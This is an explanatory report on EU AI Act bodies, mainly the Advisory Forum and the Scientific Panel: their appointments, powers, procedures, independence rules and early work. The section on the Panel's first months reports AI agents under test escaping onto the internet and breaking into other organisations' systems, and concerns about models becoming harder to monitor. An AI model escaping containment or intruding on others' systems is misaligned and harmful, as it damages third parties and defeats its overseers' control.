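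The co-chairs serve for two years, until November 2028. If their terms as members run from their appointment in June 2026, those terms end about five months earlier, and the Commission will have to reappoint both women for them to finish their terms as co-chairs.

The members also adopted the rules of procedure. The Commission described these only as a "clear framework" for how the Forum works and decides. It did not say how members vote, who can join a sub-group, or whether the Forum may propose topics. Any right to propose topics would have to be consistent with Article 67, which requires a request for formal opinions.

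Much of the November meeting consisted of briefings. The AI Office reported on its enforcement, its work on innovation, the EU KIDS Act and an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The meeting also covered recent technical developments, including AI incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Office then presented possible work streams it wants advice on. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions, which are chatbots used for company or emotional support, or AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They also discussed the Forum's future work, and the groups reported their main conclusions to the full meeting.

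These discussions are the closest the Forum is known to have come to giving advice since June. They gave the AI Office an early sense of members' views, but the Commission's account does not include the groups' conclusions. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether later guidelines on agents or companions reflect those views. A written opinion would be better evidence, and the first annual report may also help, although Article 67 sets no date for it.

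The leaders of the three AI Act bodies began to meet in November. On 16 November, the Forum heard from Jean Carberry, who chairs the AI Board, and from the Scientific Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. The European Commission says Lázaro Cabrera and Ó hÉigeartaigh briefed the Board two days later. The Panel met on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

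These exchanges gave one of the Forum's co-chairs a way to speak directly to the national governments that are entitled to request the Forum's opinions. Neither the Commission nor the Board announced such a request afterwards. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027, which would be a natural time for a first request.

The Forum's 174 members could not do much detailed work in two full meetings a year. If everyone spoke at a six-hour meeting, each would have about two minutes. The much smaller High-Level Expert Group met for 13 days in its first nine months. The Forum's sub-groups will therefore have to do most of the drafting, and a member who attends only the full meetings is unlikely to have much effect on an opinion.

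### What outsiders can do before the next call

The current terms run until about June 2028. Last time, the Commission opened the call more than ten months before it made the appointments, so the next call could come as early as 2027. The Commission can renew existing members for a second term, which might leave fewer places for newcomers. An organisation that wants to apply can use the time to build a public record of work on the AI Act, which the Commission asked for in 2025.

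Until then, the easiest way to contribute is through an existing member. Members have to cover the whole AI Act, and few will have their own specialists on standards, companion chatbots and agents alike. A researcher with relevant results can offer a member a short briefing or a proposed passage while a sub-group is still drafting. ECNL already coordinates human rights groups and public-interest researchers, and the April letter shows that individuals can join such efforts without an organisation behind them. Companies can work through their trade associations. For instance, Benzl said he would represent the members of the Czech AI association and the wider Czech AI sector.

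Outsiders can also seek an invitation to the Forum's meetings, which Article 67 allows it to extend to experts and other stakeholders. The two co-chairs are the obvious people to approach. Experts on AI agents or companions currently have the best case, because the AI Office has already raised both topics with the members. An invited expert can present evidence without taking on two years of unpaid work, but would probably have no say in the final wording. Observer status is a less realistic aim for an individual, because the only observer so far is a national research body.

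Academics who would rather speak for themselves may do better in another expert group. In April 2026 the Commission's justice department invited applications for a group that will help it write model contract terms for AI. According to the European Commission's *Expert group on AI contracting* (2026), the members will be EU citizens appointed in a personal capacity, including academics and legal practitioners. That call closed on 17 May, but the Commission lists new calls in its register of expert groups.

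## The Scientific Panel's members, powers and first months

The Commission appoints up to 60 members to the Scientific Panel in a personal capacity, so it suits academics who want to speak for themselves. Members work mainly on general-purpose AI models and have the strongest formal powers of the four bodies. A majority can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which officials must process within two weeks. A rapporteur backed by a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from an AI company. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Panel has used either power, but its members have contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

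### How the experts got in

The Commission opened the call on 16 June 2025 and closed it on 14 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Applicants needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, which the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists:

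- evaluation of what GPAI models can do and how they affect people
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks
- risks from misuse and deployment, including biological weapons and manipulation
- use of AI for cyberattacks
- AI companies' own security, including theft of models
- risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour, such as deception or self-replication
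- measurement of the computing power used in training

Most of the expertise sought was technical, but the Commission counted fundamental rights assessments as a form of evaluation and discrimination as a deployment risk, so a lawyer or social scientist could qualify. Someone whose only expertise was in CV-sorting software would have had a weaker case, because the call was for expertise on general-purpose AI.

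Candidates submitted a motivation letter of up to two pages, a CV of about four pages and a declaration of interests. They could add a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. The Panel works in English.

Candidates who met the criteria but did not get a seat went on a reserve list, which stays valid for the whole term, until about June 2028. If a member leaves early, the Commission looks there first for a replacement, so newcomers will normally have to wait for the next call. That call may have fewer free seats than in 2025, because the rules set no limit on how often the Commission can renew a member's two-year term.

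### The nationality rule in numbers

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are in the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU. On a panel of 60, that is at least 48 seats, leaving at most 12 for everyone else. Each of the 30 EEA countries should have between one and three members, but the Commission can leave a country out if nobody suitable applied or if including it would leave gaps in the Panel's expertise.

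The European Commission's published list meets the rule, with 49 EU or EEA nationals and 11 others. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three each. Six countries have two members, 16 have one and Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 experts include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

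The rule applies to members' nationality, regardless of where they work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds Ireland's only seat, works at the University of Cambridge. The rule also meant that competition varied greatly by nationality. A fourth German could not be appointed, however well qualified, while a qualified applicant from a small country may have had few rivals. Between two equally qualified candidates, the Commission had to prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

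### How a qualified alert works

Article 90 of the AI Act and the 2025 regulation set out the procedure.

1. The members need a reason to suspect one of two things. Either a GPAI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.
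2. Members can start drafting an alert at any time, on their own initiative. They must set out the facts and their reasons, and name a contact point at the company.
3. At least a simple majority of the members must approve the alert. On a panel of 60, that is 31 votes.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only when it has received that information.
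5. The AI Office then either closes the alert or takes action, after informing the AI Board.

The majority is counted out of all members, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. The Panel's rules of procedure can reduce this effect by allowing a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline.

If the AI Office acts, it can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, an evaluation can include access to a model's source code, and the Commission can appoint Panel members to carry it out. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

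The AI Office could do most of this without an alert, so the Panel's real power is to make officials examine a model and reach a decision quickly. They can still do nothing, and the regulation does not require them to explain why they closed an alert. The AI Office must publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not clearly extend this duty to alerts, so the public might never hear of one.

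Getting 31 votes could be hard when only a few members specialise in the risk in question. To build a case, three or more members can request a hearing with outside stakeholders, which the chair may then ask the secretariat to organise. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so outsiders who present evidence would leave a public record.

### Getting information from a company

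According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Panel can demand information from an AI company only by asking the Commission to do so. A rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a particular task, must make the request, and at least a third of the members (20 on a panel of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs.

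The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it refuses, it must give the Panel its reasons, which it does not have to do for an alert. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions, so national governments can notice if it keeps refusing the Panel.

If the Commission agrees, the company has to reply and can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Only the rapporteur and the members who help with the task, called contributors, can see the reply, and only for a limited time. The regulation provides for two contributors per task, so three people would normally read a document that 20 had voted to request. The AI Office can refuse them access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

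Members may find this procedure hard to use for an alert they draft on their own initiative, because only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can make the request. Members who suspect a problem before officials do will probably have to rely on published research, their own tests and what people tell them.

### Pay, time and confidentiality

The Commission chooses who works on each task, in consultation with the chair. It considers members' expertise and availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. Members can say which tasks they want, but they must do the work themselves, so a professor cannot pass it to a doctoral student.

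The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors, but only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" but sets no rate. It provides no pay for attending meetings, commenting on other members' drafts or preparing an alert on one's own initiative. With three paid roles per task, the AI Office would have to request 20 tasks before every member could have had a paid role. Applicants can therefore expect the pay to be occasional.

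The Commission reimburses members' travel costs and, where the secretariat thinks it appropriate, subsistence costs, within its budget. Members commit to attending meetings regularly, preparing for them and meeting deadlines, but neither the call nor the regulation gives an estimate of the hours this takes.

For an academic, confidentiality may be a bigger drawback than the unpaid time. Members sign a declaration that they will not reveal confidential information they learn through the Panel, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do. A rapporteur who reads a company's internal test results cannot use them in a paper or discuss them with colleagues. Members can still publish research based on other sources, though someone who studies the same model in both roles would need to keep the two lines of work separate.

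### Where the members work

Most members work in academia, according to the European Commission, and the rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of the 60 belong to its network. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced that Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin had been selected. The University of Cambridge lists three panel members who currently belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. Two other panel members used to belong to the centre, including Charlotte Stix, who once coordinated the High-Level Expert Group.

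At least one member works for an organisation devoted to AI safety. Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, according to CAIS (2026). Staff at such organisations bring useful experience because they often study the dangers on which the Panel may issue alerts, but they may also have firm views about how large those dangers are. On the declaration form, applicants must also say whether they have held a position in which they defended an opinion in the Panel's field.

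### Testing the independence rule

Members must be independent of every AI "provider". The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or GPAI model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, even for free. During their term, members cannot work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees of AI companies can join, but applicants must declare their jobs from the last five years.

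The rule is harder to apply to someone whose employer tests unreleased models for AI companies. Read literally, it does not exclude them, because they do not work for a provider and the contract is between the provider and their employer. But the declaration form includes a question about whether the applicant, or "the research entity to which you belong", has received support from an interested organisation in the last five years. This includes grants and non-monetary support, which could cover free access to a model.

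The Commission then has to decide whether the tie is a conflict of interest. If it is, the Commission can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as a ban on drafting certain opinions or voting on them. An employee of a testing organisation would probably be appointed but have to avoid work involving the employer's clients. A freelancer who tests models for a provider has their own contract with that provider and would probably have to give it up.

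A member may also have a conflict of interest if their employer has a contract with the Commission, because an alert can lead to an evaluation that the Commission might pay the employer to carry out. The rule about providers would not normally apply. The regulation has a specific rule only for a similar case, in which the Commission appoints the member personally to evaluate a model. The Commission must then check whether the member can still do their current Panel work impartially, and give that work to someone else if not. A contract with the employer falls under the general rules. The member must declare the interest, the secretariat must identify and manage any conflict, and the Commission must take possible conflicts into account when it assigns tasks.

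University staff can have conflicts too. A university that offers the public an AI tool under its own name could count as a provider, which would make its professors a provider's employees. The regulation might still allow them to serve, because it appears to bar only ties that could affect a member's independence. The call stated the ban without that qualification.

Critics foresaw these problems. Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, discussed experts with industry ties in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Such ties include contracts for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties took a stricter view in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, urging the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest rather than manage them. It also cited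 a US official's remark that truly neutral academic experts had become rare.

That remark is also a reason to doubt the ICCL's remedy. If neutral experts are rare, a total ban on industry ties would exclude many of the people who know how companies test their most advanced models. Restrictions on individual members are a reasonable compromise, provided outsiders can check them. The Commission must publish each member's declaration of interests. This is a clear improvement on the High-Level Expert Group, whose declarations it refused to release. But the regulation does not require it to publish which members sat out which tasks.

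The independence rule is also mainly about companies. Members may not take instructions from anyone, including officials, but the AI Office has considerable control over how they work. The Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules.

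### The first six months

The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian, as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the Panel recommends candidates by simple majority and the Commission appoints them. The chair and vice-chair serve for the Panel's two-year term and can be reappointed once.

The Panel's first known contribution to enforcement followed incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. On 9 October the Panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Members discussed loss of control over AI models, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

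The Commission sent both companies requests for information that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, one of the topics of the special meeting.

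The European Commission says the Panel "contributed questions" to these requests. It does not say which ones, or mention a formal request by a rapporteur backed by 20 members. The experts seem to have helped with an inquiry the AI Office was making anyway. Even so, unlike the Advisory Forum, they took part in a live enforcement case within six months of their appointment.

Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, writes that the Commission may follow the inquiry with formal proceedings in December or January and could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. People familiar with the matter told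 Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

The Panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects it needs scientific advice on. It also invited members to suggest topics. Members then discussed the scope of their first work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

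By early December the Commission had not announced any opinion or qualified alert from the Panel. Members were still deciding in late November what to work on, so the lack of opinions is unsurprising. They could have sent an alert about the summer's incidents without waiting for a request, but it would have added little once the AI Office had begun questioning both companies.
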